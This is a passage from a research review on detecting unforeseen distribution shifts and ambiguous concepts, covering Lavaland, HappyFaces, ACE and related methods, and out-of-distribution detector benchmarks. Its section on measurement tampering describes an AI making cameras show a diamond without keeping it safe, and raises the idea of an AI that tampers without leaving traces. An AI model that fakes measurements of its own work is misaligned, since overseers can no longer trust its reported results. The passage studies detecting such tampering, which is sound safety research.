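However, lava was the only unfamiliar terrain in the test maps, so a robot that avoided everything unfamiliar would have got a perfect score. The robot would take the same detour if the new squares contained gold, because the calculation above would not change. The team acknowledges this and expects that the robot will need to ask the designer follow-up questions. Lavaland therefore measures whether the robot reacts to a harmful novelty, but not how often it raises false alarms on harmless ones.

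The planner's design also drew on some knowledge of the lava. Worst-case planning depends on which outcome counts as zero, and the team compared several choices on two of the lava versions before running the main experiment. The best choice set zero at the average features of the training map, which draws the robot towards familiar routes. The team expects the right choice to depend on the situation. It thinks this one worked because the test maps usually still contained a familiar route to the target, which might not be true after a larger change.

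### How visible the lava has to be

The experiment used four versions of Lavaland, which differ in how lava appears in the robot's features. In the first, the robot has an indicator for lava that is 0 on every training square and 1 on lava. This version is the easiest for the robot, but it is unrealistic because it includes a feature for a terrain that nobody was supposed to have foreseen.

In the second version, the robot has two sensors that each recognise grass, dirt and targets. They agree on every training square, but one classifies lava as grass and the other classifies it as a target. Alice's reward relies on one sensor, but a reward that relied on the other would have led to the same behaviour on the training map. The planner accounts for both possible rewards and heads for a target that both sensors recognise. This version doesn't need a lava indicator, but the sensors still have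 to disagree about lava.

The last two versions have no terrain indicators. Each of the four terrains, including lava, produces 50 numbers from its own bell-shaped distribution. In one version, the team fitted a linear reward directly to these numbers, using 1,000 examples of the familiar terrains. Many other linear rewards would have fitted the training map about as well, and some of them penalise lava, so the planner avoided it. The results essentially matched those of the versions with indicators.

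In the other version, a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, and the reward used only the classifier's output. All the methods did worse, including the literal robot. The classifier has no category for lava, so it may label a lava square as a target, which removes much of the evidence that the square is unusual.

The results depend heavily on the features. If lava produced exactly the same features as dirt, every set of weights would value the two equally, and the robot could not tell them apart however cautious it was. The form of the reward also matters. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if the robot saw terrain only as red, green and blue values, probably no linear reward could represent what Alice wants. The robot's hypotheses would then not include the correct reward, so the robot could be confident and wrong.

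### HappyFaces and Waterbirds

Lavaland adds something new to the world, whereas the test photos in HappyFaces, an image benchmark from the company Aligned AI, only recombine features seen in training. Each photo shows a smiling or unsmiling face with the word "HAPPY" or "SAD" written across it. In the labelled training photos, every smiling face carries "HAPPY" and every unsmiling face carries "SAD". A classifier could therefore get every training label right by reading either the expression or the word.

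An emotion detector and a text reader would label a smiling face marked "SAD" differently. As with the rubes and bleggs, neither label is right in itself, because a developer might have wanted either classifier. The benchmark therefore requires entrants to produce both. Besides the labelled photos, they get unlabelled ones that include some of the conflicting combinations, but they may not use any information about which photos conflict. Once a system has both classifiers, it can show a person one conflicting photo and ask how to label it.

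The score is the average accuracy of the two classifiers. Only scores above 75% are evidence of success, because an algorithm can reach 75% without separating the concepts. For example, if both classifiers use the word and all four combinations are equally common, the word classifier will always be right and the expression classifier will be right half the time.

When Aligned AI announced the benchmark, a reader asked how it would stop entrants from cropping each photo to isolate the face or the text. Another replied that this would be cheating in a test of general ability, but that he would want a safety product to use such knowledge. Both points seem right. Engineers should use what they know about a system's likely failures, but a score that depends on this knowledge is weak evidence about failures they don't know about.

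Waterbirds is an older and better-known dataset with a similar structure. It contains images of landbirds and waterbirds against land or water backgrounds, and in most training images the bird matches the background. As with subpopulation shifts in WILDS, researchers usually report accuracy on the worst of the four bird-background groups, which might be waterbirds over land.

Waterbirds is a weaker test of unforeseen breakdown because its training data include labeled exceptions, which already show that bird and background are different things. Many methods for handling spurious correlations find such exceptions and give them more weight, which is impossible when there are none.

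*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) removes the exceptions from the training images to make a harder version of Waterbirds, called Waterbirds-CC (for "complete correlation"). An ordinary ensemble of two independently trained models reached a worst-group accuracy of only 34.8%. The paper's method, DivDis, trains its classifiers to differ and reached 82.4%. If every member of an ordinary ensemble has learned the background, they will all agree about a waterbird in a forest, and a detector that relies on disagreement will not flag it.

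### How ACE separates two meanings

*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) proposes another way to make classifiers differ. ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation) trains a network with two heads, which are small classifiers on top of a shared body. Each head classifies every image separately.

How often the two meanings conflict in the unlabelled data is important for the method. The team calls this the mix rate:

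r = P(C₁(x) ≠ C₂(x))

where C₁ and C₂ are the two concepts and x is a random unlabelled example. If 1,000 unlabelled photos include 60 smiling faces marked "SAD" and 40 unsmiling faces marked "HAPPY", the mix rate is 100/1,000, or 0.1. The developer doesn't have to know this number exactly, but must give ACE a lower bound for it.

Ten unlabelled photos in the style of HappyFaces show how the training works. Two of them are conflicting, so the mix rate is 0.2, and the developer also sets the lower bound to 0.2. The table gives invented probabilities for the two heads' answers after both have learned to fit the labelled photos.

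| Photo | Head 1: probability of "happy" | Head 2: probability of "happy" | Only head 1 says "happy" | Only head 2 says "happy" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling face marked "SAD" | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Unsmiling face marked "HAPPY" | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Each of four smiling faces marked "HAPPY" | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Each of four unsmiling faces marked "SAD" | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

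The last two columns come from multiplying the heads' probabilities. For the first photo, head 1 assigns a probability of 0.6 to "happy" and head 2 assigns 0.6 to "not happy", so the product is 0.36.

ACE divides the lower bound equally between the two directions of disagreement, so it selects 10 × 0.1 = 1 photo for each. It selects the smiling face marked "SAD", which has the highest value in the fourth column, and the unsmiling face marked "HAPPY", which has the highest in the fifth. ACE trains head 1 to answer "happy" and head 2 to answer "not happy" on the first photo, and the reverse on the second. This moves head 1 towards classifying by expression and head 2 towards classifying by the words. Both heads also continue to train on the labelled photos. ACE makes a new selection with every batch of data, so small initial differences between the heads can grow into two distinct classifiers.

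ACE does not train the heads to disagree about the other eight photos, which is why the team calls the disagreement "selective". If the developer had set the lower bound to 0.6, ACE would have had to select three photos in each direction, and so would have trained the heads to disagree even about some photos in which the word and the face agree. To reduce this risk, ACE starts with a bound of zero and raises it gradually during training.

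### What happens when the mix rate changes

DivDis and a third method, D-BAT, also train classifiers to differ on unlabelled data, but each builds in an assumption about the mix rate. DivDis pushes the heads' answers towards statistical independence. If half the faces smile and half the words are "HAPPY", independent heads will disagree on half of the photos, so DivDis suits a mix rate of 0.5. D-BAT, from *Agree to Disagree* (2022), penalises agreement on every unlabelled example, so it suits a mix rate of 1. In the ten-photo example, it would also push the heads to disagree on the eight ordinary photos.

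Daniels and colleagues compared the methods on six datasets with complete correlations. Three were simple, such as pictures of cars and trucks joined to handwritten digits. The other three were more realistic and included Waterbirds-CC and photos of faces in which hair colour matched gender. They varied the mix rate from 0.1 to 1 and measured how much better each method learned the two concepts than ordinary training did.

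ACE with a lower bound of 0.1 did best when the mix rate was 0.1, but got worse as the mix rate rose. With a bound of 0.5, it beat the other methods at mix rates of 0.5 and above but did poorly below that. DivDis peaked at 0.5 and D-BAT at 1, as expected. This pattern fits the team's proof that the correct pair of concepts gets the lowest possible loss under ACE whenever the bounds don't exceed the true rates, whereas under DivDis and D-BAT this holds at only one mix rate each. Having the lowest possible loss doesn't guarantee that the correct pair will be learned, however. Ordinary training also gives the correct pair the lowest possible loss, but it gives the same loss to many wrong pairs.

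The results for DivDis and D-BAT have independent support. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, found that each method works best near its own preferred mix rate and loses up to 30 percentage points of accuracy away from it. Accuracy also depends on the choice of network. On Waterbirds-CC, DivDis had a worst-group accuracy of 49.4% with the second-best network they tried, compared with the 82.4% that Lee and colleagues reported in their own setup. A single benchmark score for such a method therefore depends greatly on choices unrelated to the shift.

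Daniels and colleagues also tested the methods on the original Waterbirds dataset, which includes the exceptions. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the spread across runs for the worst group.

| Method | Bird type, all images | Background, all images | Bird type, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE, lower bound 0.5 | 92.8 | 90.7 | 70.9 ± 2.3 |
| DivDis | 91.0 | 72.9 | 67.7 ± 8.1 |
| ACE, lower bound 0.1 | 88.9 | 74.0 | 53.9 ± 12.8 |
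| Ordinary training | 84.7 | 63.1 | 51.1 ± 10.2 |
| D-BAT | 60.2 | 68.7 | 33.1 ± 23.4 |

Daniels and colleagues describe ACE's worst-group accuracy as substantially higher than DivDis's in the main text, but as comparable in the caption to these results. The caption is more accurate, since the gap of 3.2 points is small compared with a spread of 8.1. With the lower bound at 0.1, ACE was hardly more accurate on the worst group than ordinary training.

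ACE has a clearer advantage on the background. This matters because a detector built on ACE would flag an image when the two heads disagree, so its accuracy depends on both heads. The flag is wrong when exactly one head is wrong. With a bound of 0.5, ACE's heads are wrong on 7.2% and 9.3% of images, so the flag is wrong on at least 2.1% of images (if the errors overlap as much as possible) and at most 16.5% (if they never overlap). For DivDis, the range is 18.1% to 36.1%. ACE would therefore make the better detector on this dataset.

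### Coins and tampered measurements

Aligned AI also tried ACE on an agent that plays CoinRun, a video game in which the agent gets a reward for reaching a coin. In the training levels, the coin is always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "go to the right" earn the same reward. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained an ordinary agent on 100,000 such levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of the new levels, barely more than the 55.50% for a policy of always moving right. In one level, it jumped against the right-hand wall forever with the coin behind it.

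The ACE agent first explored 50 of the new levels without rewards. It then produced two candidate reward functions, one corresponding to reaching the coin and the other to reaching the right-hand end. A person looked at one image for each and chose the coin. After further training with that reward function, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. A cautious version that received no human answer and pursued the average of the two rewards got the coin in 65.42%.

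The single human answer was enough because the game had only two plausible goals and a person could recognise both from a picture. The agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels. The paper's conclusion calls success in one environment "a good start", which is more modest than the subtitle's reference to "solving" goal misgeneralisation, where an agent competently pursues the wrong goal.

The measurement-tampering benchmark is closer to a practical safety problem. Developers often judge an AI system's work through measurements such as camera images or software tests. An AI guarding a diamond could then make the cameras show a diamond without keeping it safe. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) introduced datasets for this problem and recommended them as a test for techniques that control how models generalise. The measurements are always right in the trusted training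 data, but some outcomes in the untrusted data look good only because of tampering. "The outcome is good" and "the outcome is good according to the measurements" are therefore equivalent in the trusted data but not in the untrusted data.

Daniels and colleagues applied ACE and DivDis to two of these datasets, one about a diamond in a vault and one of generated stories, where the task was to separate real successes from faked ones. The best method on both was "probing for evidence of tamper", with AUROCs of 0.985 on the diamonds and 0.961 on the stories. ACE came within 0.01 of it on the diamonds. On the stories, ACE scored lower than the probe but well above the two baselines, which extended the trusted training or predicted the measurements. DivDis also beat the baselines but did worse than ACE.

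The winning method trains a classifier to recognise untrusted cases in which the measurements disagree, which can happen when tampering only partly succeeds. ACE does not use this information. The team suggests that ACE may be useful if an AI is skilled enough never to leave such traces. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it, because the datasets contained traces of failed tampering.

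The team also used two helpful facts about the datasets when training ACE. Tampering occurs only when the real outcome is bad, so they trained the heads to disagree only in that direction. They also used a lower bound of 0.1, close to the true share of faked successes in the untrusted data (about 10%).

### What the builders knew beforehand

ACE, DivDis and D-BAT all need unlabelled data that already contain the shift. In the experiments, the testers added the conflicting cases on purpose. A developer would have to collect them during deployment, so ACE could not flag the first case of a new kind. It could still be useful for shifts nobody has named, since a team could run it on last month's data and look at where the heads disagree. Aligned AI has said it ultimately wants a method that works from a single image.

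Each of the main tests also contained exactly two clear human concepts, one for each head, but a real concept can split in more ways. With F concepts, at least two disagree in 2^F − 2 patterns, which is 2 for two concepts and 14 for four. Adding heads may not solve this, since Benoit and colleagues saw no meaningful gain from using more than two with DivDis or D-BAT, and DivDis got worse with as many as 64.

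They also prove that a set of classifiers can be very diverse without any of them being useful. Suppose the correct answers for two unlabelled images are "yes, yes", and three classifiers answer "no, no", "no, yes" and "yes, no". Any two of them agree on at most one image, so the set is diverse, but none gets more than half of the answers right. Methods like ACE therefore rely on the network's tendency to learn features that people also find natural. ACE also assumes that examples of different concepts form separate clusters. This assumption suits HappyFaces, where every photo belongs to one of four neat groups, but it may not suit concepts like "harm" or "consent".

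The tests also assume that each concept has a definite answer for every input. They cover cases where a concept could mean either of two well-defined things, such as the facial expression or the written word in HappyFaces. Armstrong's semi-sentient teddy bears fall outside this assumption, because people may have no settled view for either head to learn.

To compute the accuracies across mix rates, Daniels and colleagues used the true test labels to decide which head represented which concept. With two heads this is a fairly small advantage, because a person could match heads to concepts by labelling a few conflicting examples. Lee and colleagues found that 16 labels were enough to pick the better of two heads, or just one label on the pictures of vehicles joined to digits. A detector that only flags disagreement doesn't need this step.

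The lower bound on the mix rate is harder to replace. The team proposes running ACE with many bounds and watching the loss on held-out data, which should stay about the same until the bound exceeds the true mix rate. The developer then picks the highest bound for which the loss is still low. This signal was very strong on the artificial datasets and moderately strong on the realistic ones. But the team chose the cut-off for "still low" using the true mix rates and test results, which nobody would have for an unforeseen shift, and it describes the choice as ad hoc. The team also used different versions of the loss for datasets with balanced and unbalanced conflicts, and this choice significantly affected performance.

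ACE needs less outside information than its competitors. Earlier methods chose their settings using labelled examples from the new situation, even though the problem assumes there are none. ACE's other settings are chosen without such labels, using its total loss on held-out data, which combines labelled training-style examples with unlabelled examples from the new situation. For ACE, this loss tracked test accuracy almost perfectly. For DivDis and D-BAT, it was a good guide to accuracy only when the mix rate suited the method.

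The team also reports that the heads can learn to disagree over irrelevant features, a limitation that may matter more in practice. Suppose a hospital buys a new scanner that produces greyer images. One head could learn to recognise a disease, while the other gives the same answers on images from the old scanner and different ones on grey images. Both would fit the labelled data perfectly, and their disagreement would show only that the scanner is new. *Agree to Disagree* describes the same weakness in D-BAT, which fails to find diverse features when it is easier to tell new data from old. The main experiments mostly avoid this problem because their unlabelled data differ from the training data mainly in how the two concepts combine. In real deployments, data usually change in many ways at once, and most of the changes have nothing to do with anyone's values.

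Aligned AI has a commercial interest in these results. Armstrong and Gorman work there, and the company partly funded the 2025 paper, which describes ACE as "patent pending". The CoinRun paper calls it proprietary. The company also released HappyFaces and used it to compare its own method with DivDis. This interest doesn't make the results wrong, and the 2025 paper reports that another method performed best on measurement tampering. But the study by Benoit and colleagues predates that paper and covers only DivDis and D-BAT, so it supports the criticism of ACE's competitors but doesn't test ACE.

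## Testing detectors on kinds of outlier they were not tuned for

A detector that handles one prepared ambiguity, such as a smiling face marked "SAD", may still fail on a different kind of shift. To check this, testers can withhold one kind of outlier while the builders tune the detector on others, then measure how well it detects the withheld kind. The testers still have to think of that kind, but if detectors usually passed such tests, developers would have some reason to trust them on shifts nobody anticipated.

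Most detectors in these tests rely on the classifier's confidence or on distance in feature space. Others learn what to flag by training on sample outliers.

### OD-test and the third dataset

Researchers used to tune and test a detector on the same two datasets, one of ordinary images and one of outliers. *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (Shafaei, Schmidt and Little, 2019) showed that this can make detectors look much better than they are.

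The OD-test procedure adds a third dataset. Suppose the ordinary images are small photos of animals and vehicles, and the detector is a threshold on the classifier's confidence. The tester picks the threshold that best separates these photos from handwritten digits. The tester then keeps that threshold and measures accuracy on a mixture of new ordinary photos and pictures of clothing, which were not used to choose the threshold. Half of the mixture is ordinary, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

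Each of six image collections served in turn as the ordinary data, and the outliers came from seven collections and two kinds of random noise. With eight usable sources of outliers, for example, there are 8 × 7 = 56 ways to choose one for tuning and another for testing. Across all six choices of ordinary data, there were 308 combinations per method, compared with 46 for the two-dataset test.

One method trained a whole network to separate the ordinary images from the tuning outliers. It was nearly perfect with two datasets, but its average accuracy fell to 68% when the outliers came from a third. If it still accepted every ordinary image, it flagged only 36% of the new outliers. Methods with less to tune, such as a single threshold, generally lost less accuracy. ODIN, which computes a confidence score after slightly altering the image, did best on larger images, but average accuracies there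 were only 60–78%.

Shafaei and colleagues also found that, on average, more accurate image classifiers did not make more accurate detectors. So even where classifiers follow the accuracy-on-the-line pattern, a developer can't assume that the best classifier will also make the best detector.

These results come from two older network designs, and later networks score far higher on some of the same pairs of datasets. The 308 combinations reuse the same nine sources of outliers, most of which show different objects from the ordinary data. OD-test is good evidence that tuning on one source of outliers can mislead, but it covers few kinds of shift.

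### BROAD and its five kinds of shift

Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues (2023), in *Expecting The Unexpected*, built a more varied test called BROAD. The ordinary data are ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of photos in 1,000 classes. Twelve outlier datasets cover five kinds of shift:

- photos of classes that ImageNet-1K lacks
- adversarial attacks, which are small changes computed to make a classifier fail
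- images from generative models
- corruptions, namely blur, noise, snow and excessive brightness
- photos containing at least two of the known classes, so that no single label is right

The team compared 17 existing scores, mostly without tuning them on outliers. One exception was ODIN, whose default settings came from earlier tuning on new classes. The table shows the scores that ranked first on at least one kind of shift when the classifier was a vision transformer. Each cell gives the AUROC and the rank among the 17.

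| Score | New classes | Adversarial attacks | Generated images | Corruptions | Several labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance, last layer | 0.97 (1st) | 0.75 (3rd) | 0.69 (4th) | 0.83 (8th) | 0.63 (12th) |
| Mahalanobis distance, all layers | 0.89 (13th) | 0.86 (1st) | 0.72 (2nd) | 0.96 (1st) | 0.26 (17th) |
| DICE, which ignores less important weights | 0.56 (14th) | 0.78 (2nd) | 0.78 (1st) | 0.87 (2nd) | 0.61 (13th) |
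| DOCTOR, a confidence score | 0.91 (9th) | 0.59 (13th) | 0.65 (11th) | 0.82 (10th) | 0.72 (1st) |

The distance over all layers was the best score for attacks and corruptions but the worst for photos with several labels. Its AUROC on those photos was 0.26, well below chance, so a random photo with several labels scored as less unusual than a random ordinary photo about three times out of four.

Photos with several labels are also the closest of the five kinds to the breakdown of a value concept. Guille-Escuret and colleagues give the example of a system that checks photos for dangerous objects. Given a photo of a knife and a hat, it might label the photo "hat" and classify it as safe. Everything in the photo is familiar, but the classifier's scheme of one label per photo no longer works. As a control, the team took photos from the same source that contained only one of the chosen classes.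 Detection was close to chance on these, so the scores reflected the multiple labels rather than some other feature of the source.

Li and colleagues counted a similar reaction in confidence scores as a fault, because ambiguous photographs are not from a foreign source. That makes sense for someone looking for foreign data, but someone who needs to know when a label no longer clearly applies should want these photographs flagged, and a detector can't serve both purposes with one threshold.

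Guille-Escuret and colleagues combined scores to try to get more consistent results. They computed several scores for each ordinary image that the classifier had labelled correctly, then fitted a Gaussian mixture, a sum of bell-shaped distributions, to the combinations. The detector flags an image if its combination of scores is improbable under this mixture. It can therefore catch an image whose scores are each unremarkable but rarely occur together. It can also flag an image because a score is unusually low, which may help with the photos that appear especially normal when measured by the distance over all layers.

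With the vision transformer, the combination reached an average AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.78 for the best single score. Its lowest AUROC on any kind of outlier was 0.73. The gain was smaller with ResNet-50, an older network. The team reports a gain of 4.0 points in the text, but their full results show only 1.9 points over the best single score.

### Leaving out one kind at a time

BROAD shows that detector rankings change from one kind of outlier to another, but a developer also needs to know whether results on several known kinds would have led to a good choice of detector for the next one. Leave-one-kind-out testing measures this. Let A(d, k) be the AUROC of detector d on kind k. For each kind k, the tester picks the detector d with the highest average A(d, j) over the other kinds j, then reports A(d, k).

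Guille-Escuret and colleagues did not run this test, but the scores they published for the 17 existing methods are enough to work it out.

| Kind left out | Choice for the vision transformer | Result on the kind left out | Choice for ResNet-50 | Result on the kind left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New classes | DICE | 0.56 (14th) | SHE | 0.77 (3rd) |
| Adversarial attacks | GradNorm | 0.65 (8th) | SHE | 0.68 (4th) |
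| Generated images | Mahalanobis, last layer | 0.69 (4th) | ASH | 0.58 (7th) |
| Corruptions | Mahalanobis, last layer | 0.83 (8th) | SHE | 0.90 (6th) |
| Several labels | Mahalanobis, all layers | 0.26 (17th) | SHE | 0.61 (8th) |

With the vision transformer, the chosen detector's average rank is 10.2. Picking one of the 17 at random would give an average of 9, so the other four kinds of outlier did not help. With ResNet-50, the average rank is 5.6, clearly better than chance. Ranks can exaggerate small differences. For example, the scores in fourth to ninth place for corruptions on the vision transformer lie within 0.02 of each other. But the failures at 0.56 and 0.26 are large.

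The network therefore made a big difference to whether success transferred, and a developer with only the known kinds of shift could not have predicted this. For example, the last-layer distance had the best average of the existing scores on the vision transformer but the third-worst on ResNet-50. Five kinds of shift are also very few for estimating how often a detector will fail on a new kind.

### Changes of meaning and changes of appearance

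Benchmarks like BROAD treat each image as either ordinary or an outlier, usually according to its label, which can misclassify borderline cases. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found benchmarks that treated "African bush elephant" as an outlier even though "African elephant" was a training class. The paper's own benchmark, IS-OOD, instead grades images by how far they are from the training data in meaning and in appearance.

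To separate the two, the team used CLIP, the model trained on pictures and captions. They wrote captions that differed only in the object or only in the style, such as a photo and a drawing of the same thing. These captions let them find a rotation of CLIP's feature space that puts meaning in one half of the numbers and appearance in the other. The change of meaning for a test image x is then its distance to the closest training image x′ in the first half:

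D_sem(x) = min over x′ of dist(x_sem, x′_sem)

The change of appearance uses the second half in the same way. With eight levels for each, the images fall into a grid of 64 groups.

For most of the eight methods tested, AUROC rose by nearly 40 points from the smallest change in meaning to the largest. A score based on the nearest training images gained the most, about 6.6 points per level of change in meaning, but lost about 2.2 points per level of change in appearance. GradNorm, which uses the size of the network's gradients, gained only 1.3 points per level of change in meaning. Long and colleagues suggest that it relies on low-level features that CLIP does not capture.

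For many methods, the effect of appearance reversed on a second set of images, which the team generated in more extreme styles. These methods detected outliers better as the style became stranger, probably because images that look like paper cut-outs are unusual whatever they show. A tester who used only strongly stylised images could therefore mistake sensitivity to style for sensitivity to meaning. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) similarly found that standard detectors typically can't distinguish one type of shift from another.

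These results are discouraging for value concepts, which can break down when meaning changes slightly in a familiar setting, as with the patient whose blood sample now reveals facts about her sisters. IS-OOD can't show how detectors would handle this case, though, because it uses CLIP to define meaning. CLIP was trained to match pictures with captions, so it may detect a different species of elephant but not a change in what a patient has agreed to.

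### Outliers that share a misleading background

A shift can also be hard to detect because the new input contains something the classifier wrongly relies on. Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained classifiers on Waterbirds, then tested them on pictures of land or water with no bird. The correct response is to flag these pictures, since neither "landbird" nor "waterbird" applies. But a classifier that has learned to rely on the background may confidently label a lake "waterbird". In one set of results, classifiers gave this label to 93.9% of the outliers with water backgrounds.

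The team called these spurious outliers and compared them with non-spurious ones, such as house numbers and indoor scenes, which contain neither the birds nor the backgrounds. They set each detector to accept 95% of ordinary images and measured the share of outliers it wrongly accepted. The table gives this miss rate for a confidence-type score when the background matched the bird in 50%, 70% or 90% of the training images.

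| Outliers | 50% match | 70% match | 90% match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and water without birds (spurious) | 59.9% | 74.2% | 74.4% |
| iSUN scenes | 19.7% | 43.2% | 57.4% |
| LSUN scenes | 22.6% | 43.3% | 52.7% |
| House numbers | 15.3% | 25.5% | 43.9% |

Ming and colleagues conclude that detection gets much worse as the correlation in training grows. Their evidence is clearer for non-spurious outliers. The miss rate for spurious outliers rose by about 14 points, only slightly more than its spread of 12 to 13 points across four runs, and then stopped rising. That miss rate was already 60% when the background gave no information about the bird, so correlation in training can't be the only reason spurious outliers are hard to detect.

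The comparison between detectors shows more directly how a good score on one kind of outlier can fail to carry over to another. At a 70% match, the Mahalanobis distance missed only 0.8% of the non-spurious outliers but 69.4% of the spurious ones. A developer who tested it only on non-spurious outliers, such as house numbers and indoor scenes, would think the problem almost solved. Coloured digits were the one encouraging exception among the three datasets. A score based on correlations between internal features missed only 4.3% of the spurious outliers there, but it missed 58.3% on Waterbirds and 81.2% on photos of faces.

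### Predicting accuracy without labels

In October 2025, *ODP-Bench* compared methods that estimate a model's accuracy on a whole new dataset without labels, instead of flagging individual inputs. For each dataset, it measured the rank correlation between a method's scores and the true accuracies of many trained models, 1,444 across the benchmark. A correlation of 1 means the scores rank the models in the correct order, and −1 means the exact reverse. *ODP-Bench* called a method effective on a dataset if the correlation was above 0.7.

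| Test data | Type of shift | Effective methods |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Synthetic corruption of small photos | 9 of 10 |
| ImageNet-C | Synthetic corruption of larger photos | 4 of 10 |
| TinyImageNet-C | Synthetic corruption, 200 classes | 2 of 10 |
| NICO++ | Natural backgrounds | 9 of 10 |
| CivilComments | Groups mentioned in comments | 3 of 9 |
| Camelyon17 | New hospital | 2 of 10 |
| iWildCam | New cameras | 0 of 10 |
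| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on land | 1 of 10 |
| CelebA | Blond men, where most blond people in training are women | 0 of 10 |

Methods generally handled synthetic corruptions better than natural shifts, but nearly all of them handled the natural backgrounds in NICO++, and few handled the corruptions in TinyImageNet-C. The team suggests that NICO++ is easier because its shift mostly changes how images look and has little effect on which label fits a given image.

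One method, COT, compares the labels a model predicts on the new data with the true labels in a validation set. Its correlation was 0.98 on CIFAR-10-C but −0.96 on Waterbirds. A developer who validated COT on CIFAR-10-C's image corruptions and then used it to choose a classifier for waterbirds on land would have picked one of the worst available.

The team attributes such reversals to overconfidence. Models trained on CelebA, for example, confidently label blond men as not blond. To check whether small subgroups alone caused the problem, the team divided another dataset by category, which creates subgroups without a strong misleading correlation. The five methods tested on it had average correlations of 0.64 to 0.79, so the misleading correlation appears to matter more than the division into groups. But the reversals rest on small samples. The blond-men test set has 180 images, and the team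 ranked 30 models on it.

### The case for training on many outliers

A developer might not have to foresee each shift, because training a network on a large and varied collection of outliers might teach it what lies outside its task in general. Outlier exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich introduced in 2018, is based on this idea. The network trains on its usual labelled examples and also on outliers, for which it is trained to spread its confidence evenly over the labels. With ten labels, the target for every outlier is 10% confidence in each. The developer then flags inputs on which the network's confidence is low.

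Outlier exposure performs very well on standard tests. In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos, and tested it on six outlier datasets. With an ordinary confidence score, outlier exposure raised the average AUROC from 93.4 to 98.6 out of 100. The training outliers were about 300,000 random images, not selected to match the tests. This suggests that a broad sample can prepare a detector for outliers it has never seen.

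Outlier exposure lost its advantage in a larger test based on ImageNet, which included both new classes and changed appearances. Ordinary training averaged an AUROC of 82.7. Outlier exposure averaged 78.9 with photos of places as the outliers, and 71.5 with images from YFCC15M, a collection of about 15 million Flickr photos.

Wang and colleagues tried to explain this by measuring the distance between the training outliers and the test outliers. In the small tests, the training images most similar to a test outlier usually came from the 300,000 random images, but this was not consistently true in the large test. Across datasets, detection got worse as the distance grew. YFCC15M also did not match the original 300,000 images on the small tests. So a larger collection is not necessarily better, and much of the success on standard tests seems to come from using training outliers that resemble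 the test outliers. This fits the experiment by Li and colleagues in which training on cups and skyscrapers helped with bottles but not with hamsters.

Outlier exposure still helped in some cases. Using photos of places as the outliers slightly improved detection of new ImageNet classes, from 80.3 to 82.4 on the easier ones. A developer who expects the next shift to resemble known outliers should probably use them. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a comparison of detectors for plant diseases, describes a related method that adds a labelled class for outliers, and treats that method's result as a rough upper bound on performance when the outliers are known in advance. For a concept like consent, a broad collection of outliers would be much harder to obtain than random photos, because somebody would have to find or write cases in which consent breaks down.

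Another reason for optimism is that models may rank similarly on different sets of outliers. Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, noted that a vision transformer had reached an AUROC above 99.5% on one standard pair of datasets. They used a generative model to make harder outliers, some that look like the training data but show something else, and others that look different but show the same thing. Leading detectors did worse on these, but models that did better on them also did better on standard tests. If this held generally, developers could choose a detector using almost any reasonable set of outliers.

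The reversals in BROAD show that the optimistic argument doesn't hold everywhere. The two findings are compatible if rankings carry over more reliably within a kind of shift than between kinds. Wang and colleagues provide some support for this, because they found a strong correlation between performance on two families of tests that had developed separately, and both mainly test whether a detector can recognise new classes of object. The argument therefore works best for a developer who already knows what kind of shift to expect.

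### Language models and reward models

Most of this evidence comes from image classifiers, many of them several years old. Detectors for language models have since become more common, but their tests often resemble the older ones. For example, *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) tests whether a model's uncertainty separates one set of exam-style questions from another. Its four tests compare a general science set with two similar sets (labelled a small shift) and with questions on law and medicine (labelled a large shift).

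*DRIFT* (2026) tests transfer more directly. It trained a detector to predict from a language model's internal state whether an answer is true, using one of four datasets for training and the other three for testing. The detector always used the same layer, since choosing the best layer for each test would have leaked information. Most AUROCs were between 72 and 88 out of 100 when the detector had only the question, and between 75 and 93 when it also had the answer. These scores are well above chance, but all four datasets test factual truth, so moving between them is more like a change of data source than a new kind of shift. Training on all four datasets together gave stronger and steadier results, but then none of the test datasets was unfamiliar.

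Reward models are closer to human values because they score a language model's responses by how much people are expected to prefer them. Developers use these scores to train the language model or to select its answers. The scores may no longer reflect what people want when the responses differ from those the reward model learned from.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes a detector for this problem in which a second network learns to predict the reward model's internal state on typical responses. A large prediction error marks a response as unfamiliar. The paper reports that detection is "relatively robust" when the prompts used to train this network come from a different source. This is useful because developers rarely have the original prompts, but a change of prompts is only one kind of shift.

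*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), which studies how irrelevant additions to a response can upset a reward model's preferences, reports a stricter test. The team calibrated its detectors on responses with added safety warnings or endorsements, then ran them unchanged on two unseen variants. One variant used editorial notes such as "Quality tag: LOW", which shared no vocabulary with the earlier additions. Detectors that used the reward model's raw internal features stayed close to chance. Detectors that first separated those features into simpler components, using a sparse autoencoder, did much better on both variants. The choice of representation can therefore help a detector generalise. However, the experiment covered only one reward model and one dataset, and the team had still designed the unseen text manipulations itself.

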